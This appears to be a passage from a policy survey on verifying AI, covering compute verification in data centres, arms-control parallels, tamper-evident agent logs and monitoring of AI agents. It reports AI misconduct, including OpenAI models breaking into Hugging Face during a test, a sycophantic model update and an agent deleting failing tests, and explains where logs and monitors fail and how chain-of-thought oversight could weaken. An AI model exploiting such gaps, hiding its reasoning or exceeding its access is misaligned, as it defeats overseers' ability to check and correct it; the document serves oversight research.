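A proof that a model scored 96% on a test is only as informative as the test. Bicakci proposes attestation for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications, and stresses that it would show which model and scoring rules the agency used, not whether the decision was fair. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, for example, the general knowledge score was 51.4% when answers the marking program could not read were counted as wrong, and 57.4% when they were left out. A TEE could have attested to either figure. OpenAI could likewise have proved that its GPT-4o update did well on the company's tests, even though the update was sycophantic.

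A proof also covers only what the provider committed to. If the commitment includes the weights but not the hidden instructions, the provider can change those instructions, and so the model's behaviour, without affecting the proof. Song's design therefore commits the provider to its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing words as well. A safety filter that runs as a separate model would need its own commitment.

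Finally, none of these methods can show that the company isn't running another model elsewhere. A valid proof for every reply from ChatGPT would have revealed nothing about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. To find such a model, a verifier would need to know what the company's other chips were running.

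## Verifying what data centres compute

To find an undeclared model, a verifier has to account for the chips that could be running it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes how governments could do this to check one another's compliance with shared rules. Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is a co-author. The same methods could help a regulator check a company, and an AAL-4 audit would need several of them.

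Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. This covers frontier training and mass deployment but not university laboratories or home computers. They track chips because these are easier to follow than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, since frontier AI requires it.

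### Four questions

The chip owner first declares its large clusters and the workloads (jobs such as training a model or answering users) it runs on them. The verifier must then answer four questions.

| Question | A violation that only this question would reveal |
|---|---|
| Did the declared workloads happen as declared? | A developer says it trained a model on one set of data but used another |
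| Do the declared workloads obey the rules? | A developer accurately declares a model that skipped a required safety test |
| Are the known chips running anything else? | Part of a declared cluster is training a secret model |
| Are there large clusters that nobody declared? | A second data centre is missing from the list |

Suppose a treaty requires every large model to pass a test, before release, that checks whether it would help someone make biological weapons. A country declares one data centre and one model. The verifier confirms how the country trained the model and sees the model pass the test, but learns nothing about the rest of the data centre's capacity or about any other site. If the verifier had instead counted every chip in the country, it would still not know what the chips were computing.

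A country that wants to cheat will do so where the verifier is least likely to notice. If the chances of detection on the four questions are 95%, 95%, 90% and 20%, the scheme has about a 20% chance of catching a careful cheat, and raising one of the 95% chances to 99% would not change that. Small violations in several places could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each question lower than the threshold for the whole agreement.

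### Checks inside the chips

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every workload, recording its code, input data and result. Trusted execution environments produce similar attestations, but usually only for jobs the owner chooses. The certificates would reveal undeclared work only if they covered every workload and the owner could not delete any of them.

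A stronger version is a compliance lock. The chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a digital licence, which the verifier issues after seeing the certificates. Even chips at a hidden site would soon become useless without new licences. But whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the owner issue its own licences while the verifier watches.

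On-chip checks would give the most exact evidence if they were trustworthy, but security researchers have repeatedly broken such features, sometimes on small budgets. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Two rival governments would also have to trust chips designed or made by one of them or one of its allies.

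### Devices around the chips

A separate device can be much simpler than an AI chip. Both sides can agree on the design, take random samples apart, and add the device to chips that are already running.

A network tap copies some of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips. The verifier compares the copied data with what the declared workload should have produced. Tapping every connection between chips would require redesigned networking hardware, since some existing hardware is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chip. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but capture less data.

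Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are a family of proposals for placing such devices next to AI chips. They are "flexible" because the parties could update the rules the devices check. The 2024 version emphasised a tamper-proof enclosure around a whole server, with a lock to block forbidden workloads. Baker and colleagues treat the 2025 version as closely related to network taps, which can report a violation but not stop it.

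Sensors can measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. The verifier uses these readings to estimate how much computing took place and compares the total with the declared workloads. For example, 20,000 chips running for 90 days provide 43.2 million chip-hours. If the declared training run needs only 38 million, the difference equals about 2,400 chips working on something else for all 90 days.

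The estimate's margin of error can conceal more computing in a larger data centre. A 5% error is equivalent to 1,000 chips in this example but 10,000 in a data centre with 200,000 chips. Measuring each chip separately would reduce the error but could require millions of sensors.

Sensors show how much computing happened but not whether the declared run was real. To check that, the verifier repeats random segments of the run on computers it trusts, as in Shavit's design.

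In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also consider how countries could check each other's AI work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their report lists keeping logs of chip activity, repeating a fraction of it on hardware both sides trust, and classifying workloads by their power draw and data traffic. Classification doesn't expose code, weights or training data, but Baker and colleagues consider it only a supplement. It may distinguish training from answering users, but not a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

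### Looking for undeclared chips

None of these devices helps with a data centre that nobody knows about. The most direct remedy is to record where each AI chip goes from the factory until its destruction, and to inspect a random sample to check the records. Chips already in use are harder to track because the verifier would have to work out where they went.

American export controls could provide some practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who is using them and what for. The export authority, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. The checks cover only exported chips, so they would reveal little about chips a country makes for itself.

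Satellite images, public records and purchases of specialised equipment can point inspectors to a suspicious site. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one analysis found that a verifier could detect hidden sites with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s. That analysis doesn't establish the smallest site a verifier could detect, and *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that deliberate concealment needs more study.

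An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a site with 10,000 H100s could still reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month and California's 10²⁶ in under ten months.

Site inspections are not among Baker and colleagues' six main layers of verification. Inspectors can count the chips in a known building and look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, but someone has to tell them which building to visit. They would also struggle if a developer spread its training over many small sites. Tracking chips from the factory and talking to the people involved would still work in that case.

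### People who would have to know

A large AI project needs many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centres. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report. If only 20 knew, the chance would be 18%.

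A whistleblower programme can raise the chances of detecting a violation. Employees would see the relevant parts of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they could recognise false statements. They would regularly meet the verifier in person, which would make them harder to silence, and could receive a reward for a true report. Interviews can expose a violation even if no employee means to reveal it, because engineers who have agreed on a false story still have to tell it consistently. To protect trade secrets, the agreement would limit questions to compliance in both cases.

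National intelligence agencies can look for violations without permission from the country they are watching. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from these agencies. A small country without much of an intelligence service might rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has reasons to expose the other's violations.

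These methods may weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about it. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still need to know, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. But a government can choose a small team for its loyalty and keep it under surveillance, and nobody knows how often such a team would give itself away.

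### Why Baker and colleagues combine six layers

Baker and colleagues call a set of methods a layer if, once fully built, it could be used on its own to answer all four questions. On-chip features form one such layer. Taps and sensors must each be combined with other methods, such as safety tests on trusted computers and records of where chips go.

| Layer | What it adds when others fail | Main weakness |
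|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Detects violations too small for sensors to notice | Poor security record; flaws are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Don't depend on the AI chips' own security | Need readable traffic; the fullest version needs new hardware |
| Sensors and repeated workloads | Can detect extra computing even if the traffic is encrypted | Wide margins of error; need separate trusted computers |
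| Whistleblowers | Need no new technology; can report tampering with any device | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Can reveal what nobody chose to report | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Works without the other country's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and the layers failed independently, three layers would catch it 88% of the time and all six would catch it 98% of the time. In practice, some failures would be related. A team disciplined enough to produce no whistleblowers would probably also do well in interviews, so the last three layers in the table may catch fewer violations than three independent checks would.

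The technical and human layers reinforce each other. To defeat the chips' security features, a government might need people to find a flaw, alter a design or tamper with equipment, and any of them could reveal the effort. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that the on-chip, tap and sensor layers could still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could start using the human layers much sooner.

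Even a complete verification system would not enforce a fixed limit forever, because the same violation needs fewer chips each year. Baker and colleagues think verification is better suited to monitoring the most capable systems, giving others time to prepare defences before those capabilities become widely available.

### A network tap that needs no shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues worked out one of these methods in more detail. Their June 2026 paper, presented at a leading machine-learning conference, describes a "Secure Gateway Device" for the connections between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. The device is meant to work in clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

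Suppose a customer sends a question to a model on 3 May. The device computes a hash of the question as it enters and of the reply as it leaves, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer stores the originals. In August the verifier picks that record, along with others chosen at random, and the developer must deliver the originals to a protected facility. The facility checks that the originals match the hashes from May, runs the declared model on the question again and compares the new reply with the recorded one. The verifier learns whether the two replies match without reading either.

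Because the device hashes all outgoing traffic, the developer must be able to explain all of it, including traffic it would rather not declare.

Both sides need to trust the device, because a developer who controlled it could leave things out of the hashes and a verifier who controlled it could extract trade secrets. One solution would be a processor that both sides had examined and trusted, but Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

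The design lets the developer and the verifier each supply some of the parts and monitor the other's. It uses passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light into two identical copies. The verifier's processor computes the hashes and sends them out as light along a fibre. A splitter gives the developer a copy, so the developer can compute the same hashes from its own data and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Other splitters let the verifier check the parts that the developer controls. Splitters run no software, so neither side has to trust the other's code.

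Internet traffic also contains fields that must be unpredictable for security, and either side could abuse the power to choose them. The device overwrites these fields with numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side picks a random number, sends the other a commitment to it, and reveals it only after receiving the other's commitment. The device combines the two numbers by writing a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If the developer picked 0110 and the verifier 1011, the result is 1101. As long as one side chose randomly, the other can't control the result. Both sides can then use the splitters to check that the device used the right number.

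The device is a design that nobody has reported building. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. This gap may not matter much, because other engineers have built traffic filters that run at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want security specialists to try to break it.

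The design does not include the protected facility. The facility would need to reproduce a model's replies exactly, which is difficult because machines round numbers differently. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the most important remaining gap, although some recent software for running models gives identical results each time.

The device also records only what crosses the boundary. It can't show what the chips do if the results stay inside, and someone still has to watch the building for other connections. It doesn't address whether a declared workload is permitted or whether the country has other data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a larger system that includes such taps, and suggests rules the system might enforce, such as requiring that models' written reasoning stay monitorable.

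### What governments could verify now

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) estimates which agreements governments could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
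| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

To make the problem hard, Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. They still concluded that countries could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years. One of their schemes, which resembles Cankaya and colleagues' design, would put simple verification hardware in each data centre and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked to analyse the evidence confidentially.

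Their "yes" for regulating data centres is a forecast that depends on governments paying for the work. Sixteen months later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) was more cautious. The group, which includes Chinese and Western researchers, says only that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that it will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry to find practical arrangements both countries would accept.

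Harack and colleagues sort agreements by what countries promise to do, while Shih and colleagues sort ways of checking a promise into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, an outside audit is oversight, a zero-knowledge proof of a model's reply is proof, and taps or sensors in a data centre are infrastructure. The three complement one another because an auditor can judge whether a safety test was adequate, a proof can tie the result to a particular model, and infrastructure can help reveal whether other models exist.

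*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a similar progression for international cooperation. Countries would review one another's safety commitments and compliance records, verify how models and systems behave, and "explore" technical methods such as hardware attestation and privacy-preserving audits. They would begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and would accept each other's results only gradually. It is easier to start with records and evaluations, but these mostly cover systems that a country has chosen to show.

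### Lessons from arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem in 1963, when they could not agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification, as War on the Rocks points out. An AI treaty could have a similar gap, covering public products, which anyone can test, but not internal models.

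Later agreements went further, partly because verification methods improved. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Harack and colleagues write that new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

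In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda (2026) draws practical lessons from this history. Panda recommends starting the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely, defining terms carefully, avoiding worst-case thinking, and setting up an exchange between verification experts. The advice to start early seems especially relevant to AI, because a treaty that waited five years for its verification equipment would govern very different systems from the ones that prompted it.

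The comparison with arms control has limits. Arms inspectors could learn a lot by counting missiles, because a missile is always a weapon. The same chip can run a hospital's software and a cyberattack on the same day, so AI inspectors also need to know what the chips were doing, which is usually what the owner most wants to hide.

### Secrecy and sovereignty

Governments may fear that the transparency needed to prove compliance would make them less secure. A declaration of workloads would include model weights and training code, which are worth stealing. Harack and colleagues consider this trade-off between transparency and security the central political obstacle to some agreements, and think it would be especially severe for AI in weapons.

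Lawfare suggests using privacy-preserving computation so that each country sees only the result of an agreed check on the other's secret data. This is harder when the countries don't trust the same hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest a building where the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the country under inspection controls everything that leaves it. They also note that the Americans and Soviets told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker.

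A government might refuse foreign equipment in its data centres on sovereignty grounds, even if the equipment leaked nothing. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical limits do. It leaves open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies.

An ambiguous finding could be dangerous between rival countries. A power reading that doesn't match a declaration could indicate a secret training run or a faulty meter. Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. The verifier could then ask for more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. A country that refused to cooperate would violate the procedure even if nobody could prove it had broken the underlying rule.

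### Where the diplomacy stands

CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next talks to take place in November. Such a channel lets one government ask the other what happened, but gives it no way to check the answer. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes any such discussion as vulnerable to concerns about intent, access, verification and security.

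The American think tank IFP wants the United States to use the US-China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would give verifiers specific requirements to check.

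Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026. Britain will pursue the compact when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One of its four guardrails is that "independent experts can check" that developers are managing risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The others concern human control, openness about risks and incidents, and public benefit. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

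No country has agreed to the compact, and the announcement doesn't say who would choose the experts or what they could see. Checks on developers could resemble the audits that companies already accept voluntarily, with no way to look for undeclared chips. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to join.

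## Records and monitoring of AI agents at work

An inspector who knew what every chip had computed would still not know what AI agents had done with the results. Agents use tools to read files, run commands, send emails and hand tasks to other agents, sometimes for days. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running a test that the company had set up, so the workload would have looked legitimate in any declaration.

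It is hard to tell from the result of an agent's work how the agent got there. If a company asks an agent to cut its cloud bill and the bill falls by a fifth, the agent may have switched off idle servers or deleted the backups. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) argue in *Agent Flight Recorder* that agents mostly fail by taking a wrong sequence of actions, not by giving a wrong answer. Reading a customer's file and sending an email are each routine, but an agent that reads the file and then sends an email may have leaked the file. An investigator needs to know what the agent had read, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved the action, and where the command ran.

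*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a good result was the agent's first attempt or the best of many.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A log is tamper-evident if someone checking it can tell that an entry has changed. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. This example uses invented four-character hashes:

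| Entry | Event | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens a supplier's invoice for £900 | 0000 | a31f |
| 2 | Agent requests a payment of £9,000 | a31f | 7c20 |
| 3 | Manager approves the request | 7c20 | e95b |
| 4 | Bank confirms the payment | e95b | 14d8 |

Suppose someone changes £9,000 in entry 2 to £900 to hide the mistake. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, b6e4, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c20. If the forger corrects entry 3, its own hash changes and no longer matches the one in entry 4. Each repair breaks the next link, so the forger has to rewrite the rest of the log.

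Someone with full access to the log can do that. The new chain will be consistent, but it will no longer end in 14d8, so only a person who kept the old final hash can detect the forgery. For this reason *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, lets the operator copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. A company could also send the latest hash to an auditor every hour. The auditor could then detect changes to anything logged before the last hash arrived, but not to newer entries.

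### Missing and false entries

All four links would still match if the agent had paid a second supplier without logging it, or if the agent's software had written "approved" without the manager ever seeing the request. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains that hash chains and signatures protect the entries in a log, but nothing in the log reveals an event that nobody recorded. To test whether the log is complete, an auditor needs a record that the agent does not write.

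Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a firm claims that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. They first narrow the claim to emails with attachments sent in March. Before the agent sent each one, a person must have approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records the permissions, and a mail gateway records every email leaving the firm.

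For one email, the agent's log records that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, and the gateway's log shows that the email was sent, but the server holds no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim that every relevant email had a permission. For another email, nobody can tell whether it complied, because the agent's log lacks the identifier that would link it to the other records and the server's log for that hour is missing. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every relevant email in the gateway's log to a permission. Even then, the records would not show whether the person understood what they were approving.

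The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could therefore keep a large log that lacks the records an auditor needs to check a claim.

The service that receives an agent's request can also provide independent records. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a system in which that service attests to a receipt, which the agent's owner can later retrieve from a log. The owner can verify each receipt but cannot tell whether the log has withheld others. One solution is to send every receipt to several independent logs, which would all have to collude to hide it.

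### Proof of Execution

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines records with permission checks. Rhodes and Kang work at AlphaBitCore, the company developing the system. In one example, an agent has to find out how a share price has moved over two weeks.

1. The operator issues a "contract", a file stating on whose behalf the agent acts, what it may do and for how long. Here it may fetch market prices.
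2. The agent proposes an action. A separate program, the gateway, compares the proposal with the contract and signs a decision to allow or deny it.
3. If the gateway allows the action, another program, the effector, carries it out. Only the effector has the credentials to make lasting changes.
4. A recorder adds each event to a signed hash chain. Before the effector can make a lasting change, it must wait for the recorder to confirm the entry.
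5. A validator checks the permissions, signatures and hashes. It can also replay the run from saved inputs, such as the price data that the website returned. If the checks pass, the gateway signs a certificate.

If the agent tried to buy the share, the gateway would refuse the request. The validator would then reject the run if the record showed that the refused request had caused any lasting change. Rhodes and Kang give credentials only to the effector, which also makes it harder for the agent to act without leaving a record, unless the credentials leak.

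Replay tests whether the saved inputs lead to the recorded result. It doesn't test whether the website's prices were right, and it relies on the software behaving the same way each time, which language models often don't do.

Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on one computer. They simulated actions that bypassed the gateway and records that someone had altered, reordered or partly deleted, with 10,000 trials for each class of attack. The validator rejected every bad record and no good ones. This is limited evidence because each attack broke a rule that the validator was built to check. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that the figures confirm that the mechanism works as designed but do not show that it is secure. They did not test attackers who could forge signatures.

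The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. A single action took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.1 (66% longer), while a batch of 50 parallel tasks took only 4.4% longer. An agent that spends several seconds choosing each action would hardly slow down. The record of a typical eight-event run took up 1.1 KB after compression, though saved documents and web pages could add 10 to 100 times as much.

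| Method | What it can establish | What a dishonest operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system tracing | What the software reported doing, so that engineers can find faults | Edit or delete the records |
| Proof of Execution | The recorded actions had permission, and nobody has altered the record | Sign a false history, or act outside the recorded system |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated program produced this result | Use a correct result in an action that nobody authorised |

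Rhodes and Kang compare only the designs of Proof of Execution and tracing, and leave measurements for a later paper. Proof of Execution takes far less computation than proving a model's replies cryptographically, but an outsider has to trust whoever holds the signing keys. A company that controlled both the gateway and the recorder could invent an entire run. An outside body could hold the recorder's key to make this harder. The contract also has to be sensible, because an agent that follows a harmful contract still gets a valid certificate.

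### A flight recorder for agents

Bindschaedler and colleagues' design focuses on disputes between organisations. For each action, it records what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records the documents the agent used, its software versions, and any other agent that requested the work. A record of who delegated what to whom might have helped Hugging Face's staff identify the model behind the break-in, if both organisations had kept one.

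The recorder regularly publishes a hash on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party can quietly rewrite. Two companies can then check the same record without first agreeing on an auditor. Publishing one hash for every 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. Recording an event takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, so 100,000 events would add about five seconds and 51 MB.

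In tests on simulated workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms. Its labelled fields also made the logs easier to search. When the researchers used them to find safety-rule checks, every result was relevant, compared with only about one in 77 from an ordinary text search.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not try to guarantee that the records are complete. If an attacker takes over the machine, the recorder can protect older entries but cannot ensure that new ones are true. They also leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because it may be confidential and model providers may forbid customers from logging it. An investigator would therefore see what the agent did but might have to guess why.

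### What monitoring can detect

Logs help people investigate after an incident. A monitor examines an agent's activity while the agent works, or soon afterwards, and raises an alert if something looks wrong. The monitor is now often another language model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

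Monitorability depends on what the monitor can see. If a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing, the deletion alone could be reasonable cleanup. If the agent has also written "remove this so the remaining tests pass", the monitor has much better evidence of why it deleted the test. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors that read the agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, did better than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

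### Why useful signals may weaken

In May 2026 the institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues on how this evidence could deteriorate. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. The report concludes that oversight depends on features of current AI systems that developers may not preserve, and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

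The chain of thought is the most informative signal, and it exists only because today's models do much of their reasoning in text. Developers could instead build models that reason in internal states people cannot read, though the experts disagreed about whether such models would replace today's. Agents also keep their memories and exchange messages mostly in text. If a future agent stored memories as lists of numbers, or kept learning by changing its weights between sessions, investigators could read much less of what it had learned.

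Reviewers will still be able to see an agent's actions, but this exposes misconduct only when the action is recognizably wrong. They would easily notice a deleted production database, but could miss a subtle flaw in a long piece of code, particularly if the work is too difficult for them to understand. Methods that examine activations could help, but the institute did not consider them mature enough to replace the other signals.

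OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Unwritten reasoning can leave important steps out of a model's text, and control over the text could let the model make it misleading. Better initial training and some changes to models' design improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models could both increase control over the text. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The company has little reason to exaggerate the problem, since it relies on such monitoring for its own safety arguments.

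*Loss of Oversight* relied heavily on expert judgment. The institute said in its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that existing techniques still largely worked. It then began tracking the relevant features in models it tested before release. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these features were weakening, some faster than expected.

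An outsider could miss this change if the developer kept reporting only that its monitor was running. The May report therefore recommends that developers name the features their safety claims depend on and measure them regularly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators verify reports on how much step-by-step computation a company's models can do without producing readable text. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well. Evaluators could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, so they would not need to see the models' secret designs.

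### Who checks the monitor

Monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally. They work with Apollo Research, which wants to test such monitors from inside AI companies. Apollo would test, among other things, whether the monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect a group of agents running without permission, and can be trusted. Developers often build the monitor from one of their own models, so it may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches.

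An evaluator can measure how often a monitor misses misconduct only by testing it on known cases of misconduct. Suppose the evaluator mixes 300 recordings of known misconduct into ordinary traffic, without telling the developer which they are, and the monitor flags 270. Its catch rate on these cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86 to 93%. A random sample of ordinary traffic would rarely contain misconduct, but it is useful for measuring false alarms.

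OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists similar checks of the company's own monitors, including tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. Any such test is limited because the next incident may not resemble the known ones. The evaluator should therefore write some cases itself and repeat the test whenever the monitor or the agent changes.

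Outsiders can use these results without seeing the whole log. The developer could publish the catch rate, the false-alarm rate, the versions tested and a list of the systems the monitor covers, and let an auditor read selected cases on site. The list matters as much as the rates because even a monitor with a high catch rate misses all misconduct in systems it isn't connected to. METR found such gaps in coverage at OpenAI.

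### When people have to read the alerts

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 84 hours, a full day's work for about 11 people.

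People do this kind of work badly. In a 2006 review of studies of hospital prescribing software, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts. Some overrides were right, because many alerts were irrelevant to the patient, but staff who are used to dismissing alerts can also dismiss an important one. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people in a simulated baggage search missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of AI alerts missed 30% of the real ones, they would recognise only about six of the ten harmful actions in the example.

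Neither study involved AI agents, so the exact rates may not apply to them. But Gaube and colleagues cite research showing that people who oversee AI also fail to notice errors or intervene effectively, and can add errors and biases of their own.

OpenAI puts several automated stages before the human response: probes that read activations, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. This can spare staff many false alarms, but a real case that an early stage dismisses may never reach them. If each of four stages passed on 95% of the real cases it received, staff would see about 81% of them. An auditor can measure the whole system, including the staff, by planting known cases at the start and counting how many lead to the right response.

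### Sharing logs without exposing everyone in them

An agent's log may contain customers' emails, medical details, passwords and trade secrets. A company can keep the contents private and give outsiders only hashes of the records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system in which the provider stores the full records and users receive signed hashes that would reveal any later change. Users still need the records themselves to find out whether the agent did anything wrong.

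Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot work out the others. Tool names and times remain readable, and these alone may reveal something about the business. Each batch of events also has a master key, so a court could read the whole batch by forcing the company to hand over that key.

A company may also have to delete personal data for privacy reasons, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can alter. *aiAuthZ* handles this by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries but keeping their hashes and the system's decisions. Auditors can still verify the hash chain, and the log includes a separate entry for the erasure. An auditor can then confirm, for example, that the system allowed an email on 6 March, but can't read the email to judge whether the system should have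 allowed it.
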